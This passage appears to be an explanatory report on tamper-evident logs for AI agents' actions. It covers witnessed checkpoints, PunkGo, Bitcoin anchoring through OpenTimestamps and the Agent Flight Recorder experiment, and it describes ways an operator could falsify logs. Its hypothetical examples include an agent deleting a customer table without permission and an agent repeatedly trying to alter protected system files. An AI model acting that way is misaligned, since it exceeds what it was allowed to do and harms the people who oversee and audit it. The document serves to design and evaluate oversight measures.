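That comparison helps only if the damage hit the hash itself. In *Handing random bitflips*, developers discussing the Trillian log software explain that a keeper may be able to repair an entry if the bit flipped after the software computed the hash, because the tree is then correct and only the stored entry needs fixing. Ayer cites Nimbus 2018, whose keeper repaired the log by correcting the served entries until they matched the signed root.

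An operator of AI agents could also blame a mismatch on a flipped bit. If the entry's original hash survives, a verifier can check this by flipping each bit of the entry in turn and hashing the result, which takes about 8,000 attempts for a one-kilobyte entry. A match recovers the original entry but does not prove that the flip was accidental. The characters 0 and 1 differ by a single bit in the usual encoding of text, so an operator could change an exit code from 1 to 0 to hide a failed command by flipping just one bit.

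Browser makers can retire a faulty log and use others, so they do not have to determine whether the fault was deliberate. A customer in a dispute has only one log, but most of it may still be usable if an entry is damaged. The verifier can keep the damaged entry's stored hash in its place in the tree and recompute the root. If the root matches the anchor, all the other entries are confirmed and only the damaged one is lost.

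### Private logs with few readers

Cert Spotter found the Yeti fault because anyone can download a certificate log. Website owners have a reason to read these logs, and they know which certificates they ordered. An agent log may contain customers' data and business secrets, and in many cases nobody outside the company will ever read it. Witnesses never see the entries, so they cannot replace outside readers.

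*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a single-author Internet-Draft dated 31 August 2026, proposes a version of the system for private logs, including logs of agents' actions. The operator keeps the entries and sends its witnesses a signed checkpoint containing the log size, a commitment to the whole log, and the same two values from the previous checkpoint. A witness that vouches for continuity must compare those previous values with the last checkpoint it accepted and refuse to sign if they differ.

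Some of Mih's rules apply to the operator's claims as well as its data:

- An operator that publishes checkpoints must declare the longest interval between them.
- An operator that calls its log witnessed must name the witnesses, and one that it runs itself does not count.
- It must not claim any protection for the unanchored tail.

Mih also recommends that witnesses keep every checkpoint, whereas *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires only the latest. A full history is much better for a dispute a year later, because the customer can get the old roots and their dates from someone other than the operator. However, witnesses learn the log's size and growth rate, which can reveal how busy a company's agents are. Operators can hide the true count by adding dummy entries.

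According to the draft, witnessing does not rule out false entries or a second log under another name. Someone with access, such as an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, still has to read the entries.

Agent logs also have no equivalent of the browser rule that makes certificate authorities use Certificate Transparency logs. A cloud provider could in principle refuse a deletion request unless the agent attached proof that a witnessed log already contained the request. That would make omissions harder, but providers would have to agree on a format and turn away customers who didn't comply.

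### PunkGo

PunkGo applies the Merkle logs of Certificate Transparency to agents on a person's own computer. Zhang bases it on a "right to history", the principle that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware. Agents submit their actions to a central program, the kernel, which checks whether the agent may act on the target, deducts the action from a budget, adds an entry to the log and returns a receipt. The owner can require human approval for certain actions, and the kernel logs both the request and the answer. A refused request still uses 20 per cent of the budget that the action would have used, to discourage the agent from flooding the owner with requests.

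On a desktop computer, the kernel took a median of about 1.3 milliseconds to process an action that changed something, and it handled about 400 actions a second. To test whether the log exposed tampering, Zhang recorded five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The altered entry no longer matched its hash, and its inclusion proof failed against the original root.

The tamper test worked because the original root was still available for comparison. PunkGo does not yet protect against someone with full control of the computer, and on a personal machine that person is usually the owner, who also runs the agents. So the log may help owners see what their agents did, but it gives an insurer or an employer little reason to believe the owner's account.

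PunkGo still needs an outside party to receive its signed roots. This is a fairly small addition because PunkGo already exports them in a format from the same family of specifications as *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*.

The current version is slow with long logs. Creating an inclusion proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and the time grew in proportion to the log's length. Zhang tried a log of 100,000 entries but gave up because filling it took too long. An agent that acts once a second would pass 10,000 entries in under three hours. Zhang attributes the slowness to the way the kernel loads hashes from storage and expects a better method to fix it.

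Witnesses would not make up for what the kernel fails to capture. The agent runs each command itself, then submits hashes of the input and output to the kernel, which checks their format but not whether they match anything real. Zhang compares this to certificate logs, which record what an authority issued without vouching for it. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a bank can recognise a certificate it never ordered, while PunkGo's user may have no independent way to know what the agent ran.

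By default, the kernel also doesn't log actions that it refuses outright. When Zhang submitted 20 actions, 5 of them forbidden, the log recorded only the 15 permitted ones. An agent could try repeatedly to change protected system files, and its owner would find no sign of the attempts in the log. Zhang describes logging refusals as an optional extension.

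## Anchoring in Bitcoin with OpenTimestamps

A witness has to stay honest, protect its key and keep its records for as long as anyone relies on its signature. An operator that doesn't want to depend on any one organisation for that long can anchor its Merkle roots in Bitcoin instead.

Bitcoin stores payments in a chain of blocks. About every ten minutes, a participant called a miner adds a block, which begins with an 80-byte header. The header contains the hash of the previous header, the Merkle root of the block's transactions and a time that the miner fills in. To get a header accepted, the miner must try huge numbers of variants until one has a small enough hash, a process called proof of work. Anyone who wants to change an old block must repeat the work for that block and every later one, and overtake the other miners.

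A Bitcoin transaction can carry a short piece of data, so an operator could pay a fee to store each root in its own transaction. OpenTimestamps, a free program by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, lets any number of people share one transaction.

### From a log root to a block

Suppose the operator's log holds 10,800 entries at 15:00. As Todd, in *opentimestamps announcement*, describes the system, the root goes through five steps, simplified here so that each tree has only two branches:

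1. **Submission.** The operator hashes the root together with the log size and the log's agreed name, which gives c. Its software adds 16 random bytes, r, and sends c1 = H(c ‖ r) to an aggregation server. The random bytes prevent the server from recognising c.
2. **Aggregation.** The server combines all the hashes it receives within one second into a Merkle tree. If a stranger has sent s, the root is g = H(c1 ‖ s). The server passes g to a calendar server, which stores such roots and gets them into Bitcoin.
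3. **Transaction.** The calendar server combines g with another root it has received, f, to get k = H(f ‖ g). It puts k, which is 32 bytes long, into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. **Block.** A miner includes the transaction in a block. Bitcoin hashes everything twice, so if p and q are the parts of the transaction before and after k, its hash is t = H(H(p ‖ k ‖ q)). With one other transaction, u, the block's Merkle root is M = H(H(t ‖ u)). The header contains M.
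5. **Completion.** The operator's software downloads the missing values from the calendar server and saves them in the proof.

The completed proof is a list of instructions: append r, then hash; append s, then hash; prepend f, then hash; and so on up to M. It ends with the number of the block. A verifier computes c from the log, follows the instructions and compares the result with the Merkle root in that block's header.

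The proof deliberately leaves out the block header. *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016) explains that producing a single block is relatively easy, and that a forger could reuse it for any number of fake timestamps. The verifier therefore has to get the header from the real chain. All headers up to block 942,485, mined in 2026, take up about 75 megabytes, so a verifier can keep its own copy.

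### Pending and completed proofs

About a second after submission, the operator has a pending proof. It contains the instructions up to g and the address of the calendar server, but no block number, because g is not in a block yet. According to Todd, the calendar server promises to get g into Bitcoin within a reasonable time and to keep the rest of the proof publicly available indefinitely. If the server breaks either promise, the operator may be left with a proof that nobody can check. The server cannot create a false early date, though, because it cannot insert a hash into an existing block.

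Operators can protect themselves by using several calendar servers and completing each proof promptly. Todd's program used two servers by default at its launch, and one working server is enough. Once the proof is complete, the servers are no longer needed.

As with signed tokens, the customer should receive a copy of each pending proof immediately, in case the operator discards its own. The customer can then download the rest of each proof from the calendar server without the operator's help.

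### Waiting times and cost

A root can take minutes or hours to reach a block. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) reports waits of 6 minutes, 44 minutes, and 1 hour 53 minutes for three batches in August 2026. The software checked every five minutes, so the true waits may have been slightly shorter. Three batches from one service are too few to give a reliable average.

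The verifier then has to wait for more blocks, because miners occasionally replace the newest ones. Fassbender requires six confirmations, counting the block that contains the root. The other five take about 50 minutes, so these batches would have taken about 1 to 2.75 hours in total.

The delay also increases the number of recent log entries that are not yet anchored. If an agent logs one entry a second and the operator anchors every hour, a wait of 1 hour 53 minutes leaves up to 10,380 entries not yet anchored in a block.

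The public calendar servers charge nothing. They pay the Bitcoin fee and share one transaction among all their users, so an operator could anchor every hour, or 8,760 times a year, without paying fees. An operator that writes its own transactions has to pay for each one. The verifier's main expense is running a Bitcoin node, a program that downloads and checks the chain. A "pruned" node, which deletes old transactions after checking them, is enough.

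### A draft specification

The waiting times come from the September 2026 version of an Internet-Draft, a working document that is not an internet standard. Jonna Fassbender wrote the draft for SCITT, a design for logs of signed statements about software and other digital files, but the method also works for agent logs. She works for Umarise, which runs an anchoring service.

The April version, *External Temporal Anchoring for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), sets out eight steps for checking a proof:

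1. Hash the file.
2. Compare the result with the hash supplied alongside the proof.
3. Read the proof and check that it starts from the same hash.
4. If the proof is still pending, return "unverifiable".
5. Follow the instructions to find the value that should be in the Bitcoin transaction.
6. Fetch the transaction and compare the values.
7. Take the median time of the 11 preceding blocks as the date.
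8. Return "valid".

The draft's public record marked this version as needing revision in early May, and five more versions had followed by September. The latest has eleven steps and is considerably stricter. The verifier now follows the instructions all the way to the block header, and so no longer has to trust a service that supplies transactions. The verifier must also establish that the header belongs to the valid chain with the most work behind it, and agreement between two websites is not enough to establish this.

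The September version also makes six confirmations compulsory. In April, Fassbender wrote that the procedure required a minimum number, but none of the eight steps checked for one. A verifier must return "unverifiable" if it cannot complete a check, and "invalid" if the evidence contradicts the proof.

Umarise's own software does not yet follow all these rules. Fassbender acknowledges that its public verifier gets headers from a single website, so under the draft it should never return "valid". Tiago Pinto wrote an independent implementation from the draft, and in August he successfully checked one Umarise proof against his own Bitcoin node. He had only the file's hash, so he could not confirm which file the hash belonged to.

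### Single statements and whole logs

Fassbender distinguishes anchoring a single statement from anchoring a log's root. In an agent log, a statement could be one entry, such as a customer's approval. The proof for that entry dates it without involving the rest of the log, but does not show whether the operator has deleted the entries around it. A root anchor covers all the entries at once, and a customer can still check one of them with an inclusion proof.

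The two kinds of proof look identical, because each starts from 32 bytes with no label. The September version therefore warns that a bare root identifies neither the log nor its size. It recommends anchoring a record that also contains:

- the service's identity and the type of log
- the log size or sequence number
- the hash function
- a reference to the previous record

The draft leaves the exact format for others to define. In April, Fassbender claimed that any two parties could detect conflicting versions of a log by comparing their anchored roots. The later version corrects this claim, adding that the parties also need to know that both roots are for the same log at the same size.

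Both versions state that a proof does not show who created a file or that the file was new when its hash entered the block. The September version adds that an anchored log may be incomplete. Fassbender also points out that an operator can anchor a false record as easily as a true one.

### Why the April date is wrong

Step 7 of the April version takes the median timestamp of the 11 blocks before the one containing the hash. Fassbender argues that the file existed by that median time because the block was mined later. But the hash only shows that the file existed before the block was mined, so the file could have been created after the median time.

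Suppose blocks arrive exactly every ten minutes with accurate times. The operator creates and hashes a file at 12:00, and the hash enters the 12:10 block. The 11 preceding blocks have times from 10:20 to 12:00, with a median of 11:10. The April rule would date the file to 11:10, 50 minutes before it existed.

This error could change the outcome of a dispute. If an agent deletes a table at 11:40 without permission, then at 12:00 the operator could invent an approval and anchor it as a single statement. The rule would date the approval to 11:10, before the deletion.

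The argument is also flawed because Bitcoin requires the time in a new block to be later than the median, but does not require the median to be earlier than the real time. If enough miners set their clocks ahead, the median can be ahead too.

The September version drops the claim. Its formal result is that the file existed before the block at a given height (the block's position in the chain). It gives the block's time only for information.

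### Which date a verifier can use

Bitcoin has two rules for the time in a block:

- It must be later than the median of the 11 preceding blocks.
- A node rejects the block if its time is more than about two hours ahead of the node's own clock.

Neither rule prevents a miner from setting a block's time too early. In the example, the miner of the 12:10 block could have written 11:11, and nodes would have accepted it. Block times do sometimes go backwards. Fassbender mentions block 156,114, whose time was about two hours earlier than the previous block's. Bitcoin's rules alone therefore don't establish the latest actual time at which a block could have been mined, so a verifier also has to make some assumption about the miners.

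Todd proposes a reasonable assumption. The verifier looks at the block that contains the hash and at several blocks after it, takes the latest time in any of them and adds two hours. If N is the number of blocks, starting at height x, the date is:

T = max(time of block x, …, time of block x + N − 1) + 2 hours

This works if at least one of the N blocks comes from an honest miner whose clock is no more than two hours slow. That miner produced its block no earlier than the block containing the hash, so its timestamp plus two hours cannot be too early. Todd allowed two hours for mistakes such as a wrong daylight-saving change or a faulty time server. He took the figure from Bitcoin's two-hour limit on future timestamps, reasoning that larger errors would visibly disrupt the network and miners would probably correct them.

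With six blocks, the latest time in the example is 13:00, so the verifier can conclude that the file existed by 15:00.

| Method | Block time accurate (12:10) | Block backdated to 11:11 | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 preceding blocks | 11:10 | 11:10 | no |
| The block's own time | 12:10 | 11:11 | only if the miner was accurate |
| Latest of six block times, plus two hours | 15:00 | 15:00 | yes, under Todd's assumption |
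| Arrival time at the customer's own node | about 12:10 | about 12:10 | yes, if the customer's clock is right |

The chance that dishonest miners produced all N blocks is q^N, where q is their share of the mining power. If q is one fifth, six blocks are enough for more than 99.99 per cent confidence that an honest miner produced at least one of them. If q is one half, it takes seven blocks to reach 99 per cent.

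Tom Harding, another participant in the discussion, objected that dishonest miners could build a separate chain instead of waiting for a lucky run. Todd agreed that his formula did not cover this, but replied that a verifier whose node follows the chain with the most work would reject the separate chain, unless an attacker had cut the node off from honest ones. If dishonest miners control more than half of the mining power, no choice of N helps, because they can ignore everyone else's blocks.

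For an ordinary dispute, a verifier should therefore wait for six confirmations, take the latest of the six block times, and add two hours. This usually gives a date about three hours after the hash entered the chain. The verifier should not use small differences in block times to decide which of two files came first. Todd notes that a hash submitted earlier can end up in a later block.

Software often doesn't show this uncertainty. When Todd's program checks its sample file, it reports that the data existed "as of Thu May 28 15:41:18 2015 UTC", even though he considers block times reliable only to within two or three hours. Fassbender now requires software to show users that the miner supplied the time. None of Umarise's programs do this yet.

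### The case for Bitcoin, and the objections

Bitcoin is most useful when a proof may have to outlast the organisations involved. A verifier can check a completed Bitcoin proof even after the operator, the calendar server and Umarise have all shut down. The proof also doesn't depend on any key, whereas a stolen timestamping authority key can cast doubt on every RFC 3161 token signed with it.

The proof still depends on SHA-256, which Fassbender says might fail in two ways. If someone learns to create two files with the same hash, existing proofs remain sound, because a cheater would have needed both files before anchoring. But if someone can find a new file that matches an old hash, an existing proof no longer shows which file was anchored. An operator that keeps logs for decades would have to renew its anchors before that happens.

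The coarse dates are a serious drawback for agent logs, and anchoring more often does little to improve them. Suppose an agent deletes a table at 14:10:30 and the operator submits a root at 14:12. Even if the root enters a block six minutes later, Todd's method gives a date of about 17:08. The proof therefore cannot rule out that the operator learned of the deletion at 14:30 and then added an approval to the log.

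Todd (2017), in *Disposable Key Trusted Timestamping Design*, considers accuracy to within a day or two adequate for most purposes, but says that more precise uses, such as dating log entries, need a trusted timestamp as well as Bitcoin. An operator can get an RFC 3161 token for the exact minute and anchor the same root in Bitcoin for the long term. Cisbani, Ribaudo and Damiano (2026), in *Distributed Ledger Time-Stamp*, propose a standard way of adding ledger records to such tokens. A token from a qualified provider also has the legal presumption under eIDAS that a Bitcoin proof lacks. Bitcoin alone is still good evidence when the suspected edit came long after the original entry, for example if a customer sues in December over an entry from March.

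OpenTimestamps also keeps no register of an operator's logs, so a verifier cannot tell whether the operator anchored several versions of the same day's log. Todd describes the same problem with chat records, where someone who knew which statement would matter could have timestamped two conflicting versions.

An operator could solve this by writing its own chain of Bitcoin transactions, each spending money from the one before. Bitcoin doesn't allow the same money to be spent twice, so the chain cannot split into two histories. If the contract names the first transaction, a verifier can follow the chain and find every root. Todd discusses a dedicated chain for keeping timestamps in order, but warns that it would be more complex, more expensive and harder to keep available. The operator could also use a register run by a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain. Or it can keep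 using the free calendar servers and have witnesses check that each new root extends the last.

Every proof still depends on one network. If a single group gained most of Bitcoin's mining power, it could replace recent blocks and give new ones misleading times. Rewriting months of history would be much harder, and anyone who had kept the old headers would notice. It also seems unlikely that anyone would attempt an attack on that scale to win a dispute over an agent's log. Outages and long delays are more realistic problems, and the operator can use a second kind of anchor to guard against them. OpenTimestamps was designed to hold several anchors in one proof, but Fassbender's rules cover only Bitcoin, and another blockchain would need its own minimum number of confirmations.

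## An experiment: the Agent Flight Recorder

A smart contract can keep the public list of roots that OpenTimestamps lacks. Bindschaedler and colleagues built the Agent Flight Recorder around such a contract and described it in September 2026. They measured the overhead of logging and anchoring, and tampered with the log in several ways to see what a verifier would notice. The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python, plus a contract of about 30 lines.

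The Agent Flight Recorder is designed to protect against an intruder who takes over the agent's machine at some point and then changes earlier log entries. An operator controls the machine from the start, so some of the experiment's results are weaker evidence that the design works against an operator than that it works against an intruder.

### Eight fields for each action

The recorder intercepts every tool call and writes an entry with eight fields. The examples here describe entry 7,830 in the log of an agent that starts at noon, acts once a second and deletes a table at 14:10:30.

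| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | the tool and arguments the model proposed | delete the customer table |
| Policy evaluation | the rules that applied, their verdicts and the policy version | freeze rule, version 12: ask a person |
| Human approval | who approved, when, and what the screen showed them | none |
| Execution | the exact command the software sent | the database command |
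| Effects | the result, the change or the error | table deleted |
| Context provenance | hashes of what the agent had read, and the environment it worked in | two documents; production |
| Code provenance | hashes of the agent program, its tools and add-ons | three hashes |
| Delegation provenance | which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | none |

Intent and execution are separate fields so that a verifier can see whether the software changed the command on its way to the tool. The entry leaves out the model's reasoning because, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues, reasoning traces differ between models and versions, they may contain private or proprietary material, and a model provider's contract may forbid logging them.

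The approval field is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. For real deployments, the paper recommends a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. It also recommends a signed token for delegation between companies.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one test, a search by field for the rule that had evaluated a destructive command returned only the correct entry, while a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of them correct. But the researchers planted the failures in the test and wrote the queries themselves, and plain text search is a weak baseline. Anchoring also played no part in the improvement.

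### Chaining the roots of batches

The recorder hashes a short header for each entry. The header contains the sequence number, the time, the tool's name and a hash of the eight fields. It also contains the hash of the previous header, so the headers form a hash chain.

After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over that batch alone. Write M_t for the Merkle root of batch t, with batches counted from 0. The recorder then hashes it together with the result for the previous batch:

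- R_0 = H(M_0 ‖ 32 zero bytes)
- R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

The operator anchors R_t. Entry 7,830 is in batch 78, which covers entries 7,800 to 7,899. Rewriting that entry changes R_78 and every later root but not R_77, so a verifier can narrow the earliest change to one batch.

To check entry 7,830 alone, a customer needs the entry's header, seven hashes from the batch's tree, and R_77, which anyone can read from the blockchain.

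The chained design needs more data than a single tree to show that a late root extends an early one. For a million entries in batches of 100, the operator has to send the Merkle roots of up to 9,999 batches, which is about 320 kilobytes, while a single tree needs less than one kilobyte. The larger download is still small, and it reveals none of the entries.

### What the contract stores

When a batch is full, the operator's software sends the contract a transaction containing R_t and a back-pointer, H(R_{t−1}). The contract records both, along with the batch number, the sender's account and the time of the block. No log entries go to the blockchain.

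A verifier can detect a missing batch by checking that each back-pointer matches the previous root. This check doesn't prove that each root was computed from the previous one, because the operator supplies the back-pointer as a separate value. An operator that has rewritten batch 78 could compute R_79 from the false history and still send the correct hash of the R_78 already on the blockchain. The verifier can expose this by asking for M_79 and hashing it with the anchored R_78, or by recomputing every root from the entries.

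### The repeated last entry

The recorder's Merkle tree has a flaw that Bitcoin's developers had to deal with in 2012. When the number of entries in a batch is not a power of two, the software repeats the last entry to fill the gap, so two different lists can have the same root. *CVE-2012-2459 (block merkle calculation exploit)* (2012), a message to Bitcoin's developer mailing list, gives the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] as the simplest example.

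In Bitcoin, an attacker could have copied the last transaction of a valid block to make an invalid block with the same Merkle root. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* explains that a node that saw the invalid block first would remember its hash as bad and then reject the valid block. Developers fixed the fault before anyone is known to have exploited it, but a 2016 release reintroduced a variant, and they found another in 2023.

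In an agent log, the flaw could make one action look like two. Suppose a short batch has three entries, and the last is a payment of $500. To charge the customer twice, an operator could present four entries, with the payment repeated, and the root would still match. The operator could also give the customer valid inclusion proofs for the payment at both positions. A full batch of 100 is also vulnerable, because 100 is not a power of two.

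A verifier will reject the longer list if it checks either the sequence numbers or the hashes of previous headers. Both copies of the payment have the same sequence number, and the second copy has the wrong hash for the previous header. The same check stops an operator from using the flaw to hide a real payment, because two genuine payments would have different sequence numbers and therefore different hashes.

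A program that checks only Merkle proofs would miss the repeat unless it also had the number of entries in the batch. Bitcoin nodes receive the number of transactions with each block and use it to check the tree's shape. The Flight Recorder's contract does not store a count, but the operator could include one in the data it hashes for each anchor. The operator could also adopt Certificate Transparency's splitting rule, which never repeats an entry.

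### Disclosing three entries out of a thousand

The recorder can encrypt the eight fields of each entry under a separate key, so that an operator can show an auditor three entries without exposing the other 997. It derives the keys with HKDF, a standard function that turns one secret into many keys and that nobody can feasibly run backwards:

1. From a master secret and the batch number, it derives a batch key, K_t.
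2. From K_t and the entry's identifier, it derives the entry's own key, k_{t,i}.

For entry 7,830, the operator sends the auditor the encrypted fields and the entry's key. The auditor decrypts the fields, hashes them, compares the result with the hash in the header and then checks the header against the anchored root. The key for entry 7,830 doesn't help the auditor read entry 7,831.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say this works only when the operator cooperates. If a court orders the operator to hand over K_78, the recipient can read all 100 entries in that batch.

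### Destroying keys and data protection

A person whose data appears in an entry may ask the operator to erase it. As in aiAuthZ, the operator can destroy the decryption key to make the content unreadable, and keep the hashes so that the log can still be verified.

Deleting the entry's own key is not enough, because the operator can derive it again from K_t. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or replace the batch key. But K_t comes from the master secret, so anyone who has that secret can recover K_t. To erase one entry permanently, the operator would have to re-encrypt everything else it wants to keep, using new keys, and then destroy the old master secret.

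An independent random key for each entry would be much more convenient, since the operator could delete one key and keep the others. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 entries would take only 3.2 megabytes. If nobody else has a copy of the encrypted content, the operator can also delete the content itself. Destroying keys is mainly useful for copies that the operator cannot reach, such as old backups.

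It is unsettled whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no legal claim, but write that the answer depends on the jurisdiction, retention rules and whether the remaining data can be linked to the person.

The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, gave a partial answer in July 2026. According to its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), encrypted personal data is still personal data. Destroying the key makes the data unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption, and it doesn't help if the key has already leaked. Erasing data held outside the blockchain may be enough to prevent anyone from identifying the person later, depending on the method and the facts of the case.

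The EDPB treats hashes of personal data as personal data. If the operator adds a long random value (a salt) to the data before hashing, deleting the salt should break the link between the hash and the person. Unsalted hashes are generally not good enough for personal data on a public blockchain.

The Flight Recorder's header keeps a hash of the eight fields after the key is gone. The design as described adds no salt, so somebody who knew most of an entry could guess the rest and check the guess against the hash. To prevent this, the operator would have to add a salt to the fields and delete it together with the content.

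The operator keeps the headers, and the blockchain holds only roots. Testing a guess about one entry against a root requires the other hashes, so the public data reveals very little. The sender's account may still be a problem for someone who runs a personal agent, since the EDPB counts account identifiers as personal data if they can identify an individual. The EDPB also recommends blockchains with restricted membership unless there are documented reasons to choose otherwise. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose an open one so that anyone could check the anchors. An operator whose anchors fall under the GDPR would have to justify that choice.

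Slaughter and May regrets, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, that the board did not explain further when encryption or hashing makes data effectively anonymous. An operator that relies on key destruction therefore takes a legal risk, but using salts and independent keys reduces it.

### Speed and storage

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the system, each adding one part to the version before it. They generated artificial logs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tool calls. The calls were of eight kinds, in proportions based on public documentation, and about 15 per cent of them ran at the same time as others. The researchers ran each test 30 times on one Apple computer. For 10,000 calls, the results were:

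| Version | Median time per entry | 99th percentile | Bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Eight fields in a compact format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle batches | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, so none of the median times would noticeably slow an agent whose tool calls read files or use a network. The full system takes about 48 µs in total, which is about 27 µs more than the ordinary log, although the paper's summary says that it "adds" about 48 µs.

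The 99th percentile is much higher because one entry in a hundred closes a batch. The recorder then has to build the tree and, in the full version, prepare and sign a transaction. The 30 milliseconds do not include sending the transaction. An operator could do this work in the background while the agent continues.

An agent that acts once a second would produce about 44 megabytes of logs a day at 512 bytes an entry. Real logs could be much larger, depending on how much output the tools return.

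The researchers also replayed five records of a real coding agent, SWE-agent, working on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs. The full system added about 14 µs to a median of 2.4 µs. The records contain only 38 actions in total, so they provide little evidence about agents that run for hours. All 38 were shell commands, file edits or file reads, so the experiment did not test the approval and delegation fields, which would matter most in many disputes, on real data.

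### What an anchor costs

Ethereum, a blockchain built to run smart contracts, measures a transaction's work in units called gas. The sender pays for each unit in ether, the network's currency, at a price usually quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether.

Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a secondary network that processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. An anchor used 91,800 gas on average. Because money on the test network is worthless, they projected the cost from assumed prices: $2,500 for an ether, with gas at 30 gwei on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on the secondary network. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, which need 1,000 anchors, the arithmetic is:

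- **Ethereum:** 91,800 × 30 gwei = 0.002754 ether, or $6.885 an anchor and $6,885 in total.
- **Secondary network:** 91,800 × 0.01 gwei = 0.000000918 ether, or about $0.0023 an anchor and $2.30 in total.

The Ethereum figure is far too high for 2026. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide on ethereum.org, puts daily average gas prices near 0.5 gwei in April, with ether at about $2,350, and calls 10 to 30 gwei an outdated default. At the April prices, an anchor costs about 11 cents and 1,000 anchors cost $108, which is 1/64 of the paper's estimate. Ether had fallen to $1,603 by 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Ether Quoted at $1,603 on Binance Spot Market* (2026). If gas were still at 0.5 gwei, 1,000 anchors would cost about $74.

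The cost depends on the number of anchors, so smaller batches cost more but leave fewer entries open to change. For 100,000 entries at one a second, the options are:

| Batch size | Longest exposure before anchoring | Anchors | Ethereum, paper's prices | Ethereum, April 2026 prices | Secondary network, paper's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $1,079 | $22.95 |
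| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $216 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $108 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 200 | $1,377 | $22 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 100 | $689 | $11 | $0.23 |

Halving the batch size halves the exposure and doubles the cost. The times assume that the agent logs entries at a steady rate, and they exclude the wait for a block.

An agent that acts once a second writes about 31.5 million entries a year. Anchoring them in batches of 100 would cost about $34,000 on Ethereum at April prices, compared with roughly $700 on the secondary network. Anchoring hourly on Ethereum would cost about $945.

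Many secondary networks rely on a single computer, the sequencer, to order transactions, and its owner could delay or refuse an operator's anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that users can bypass the sequencer by submitting transactions to the secondary network through Ethereum. At 2026 prices, an operator that anchors hourly can reasonably avoid the problem by anchoring on Ethereum directly.

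### What the detection rates mean

To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at eight positions spread through the log and at the last two entries. They tried four attacks on each version of the system. The verifier raised no false alarms.

| Attack | Ordinary log | Eight fields | Hash chain | Merkle batches | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
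| Delete an entry | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Record a different history (fork) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the tests behind the first three rows, the attacker changed the log but did not rebuild the hashes that depended on the change. The results therefore do not rule out the need for an outside party, even though Merkle batches alone caught every attack. The hash chain caught an edit because the next entry still contained the old hash. It missed the edit to the last entry, which has no successor, and so caught 90 per cent of the edits. That percentage reflects the choice of ten positions, since an edit at a random place in the log would hit the last entry only once in 10,000 times.

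The Merkle batches also caught that edit, because the recorder had already stored the hashes of the batch's entries. But an operator could replace those hashes too, and without anchoring, every such rewrite would go undetected.

The test in the fork row comes closest to what such an operator would do. The researchers recorded one history with anchoring, then used a separate recorder to produce a second history with the same beginning. Both were internally valid, so it was impossible to identify the original by checking either log alone. When the verifier compared the second history with the anchored roots of the first, every batch after the fork failed to match, at all ten positions.

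This result is the paper's best evidence for external anchoring, but it is more a test of the software than a measured success rate. Two different histories cannot feasibly have the same root, so a correct program will always find the mismatch. The test covered only recorded actions in anchored batches, so the result does not apply to omitted actions or the unanchored tail.

The verifier in this test also knew which anchors belonged to the original, so the result does not cover an operator that anchors parallel histories from different accounts.

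Someone still has to compare the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest requiring each operator to deposit money with a contract, which would pay it to anyone who proved fraud. This would give strangers a reason to look for two conflicting roots from one account, but it would do little to catch an operator who used a second account that nobody had connected with them.

### Whether the parties need a prior agreement

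Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that, of the methods they compare, only on-chain anchoring needs no prior agreement between the parties to a dispute. They argue that parties who use a timestamping authority or a transparency log must agree beforehand whose service to trust. Anyone who has the entries and proofs can check them against a public blockchain.

The claim is true only in a narrow sense. The verifier still has to know before a dispute which contract and account to rely on, and the paper requires each recorder to publish both. The parties also have to arrange access to the entries and the decryption keys separately.

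Suppose one company's agent asks another company's agent to delete some old files, and it deletes the wrong ones. The companies have no contract about logs. The second company produces a log in which the first company approved the deletion, and names an account whose anchors match it. The first company can confirm the dates, but it cannot tell whether the second company had another account with a log less favorable to it.

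The agents could exchange the addresses of their contracts and accounts when they first communicate, and each could record the other's details in the delegation field. Once the first company had anchored that entry, the second could no longer credibly claim to have used a different account. The companies would still have to agree in advance on which log counts, but software could make that agreement automatically for each new pair of agents.

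The contrast with timestamping authorities is also overstated. A verifier can accept a token from a well-known authority even if the parties never agreed on an authority. The blockchain's clearer advantage is that an operator cannot remove an inconvenient anchor from its account's history, whereas it can throw away a token that only it holds.

### The missing comparison

The experiment does not include a timestamping authority, signed digests or any other form of outside anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave these to future work because, they explain, they would have had to build a comparable system for each. Their finding that only the blockchain version allowed neutral verification is therefore based on a comparison with four versions that had no outside party.

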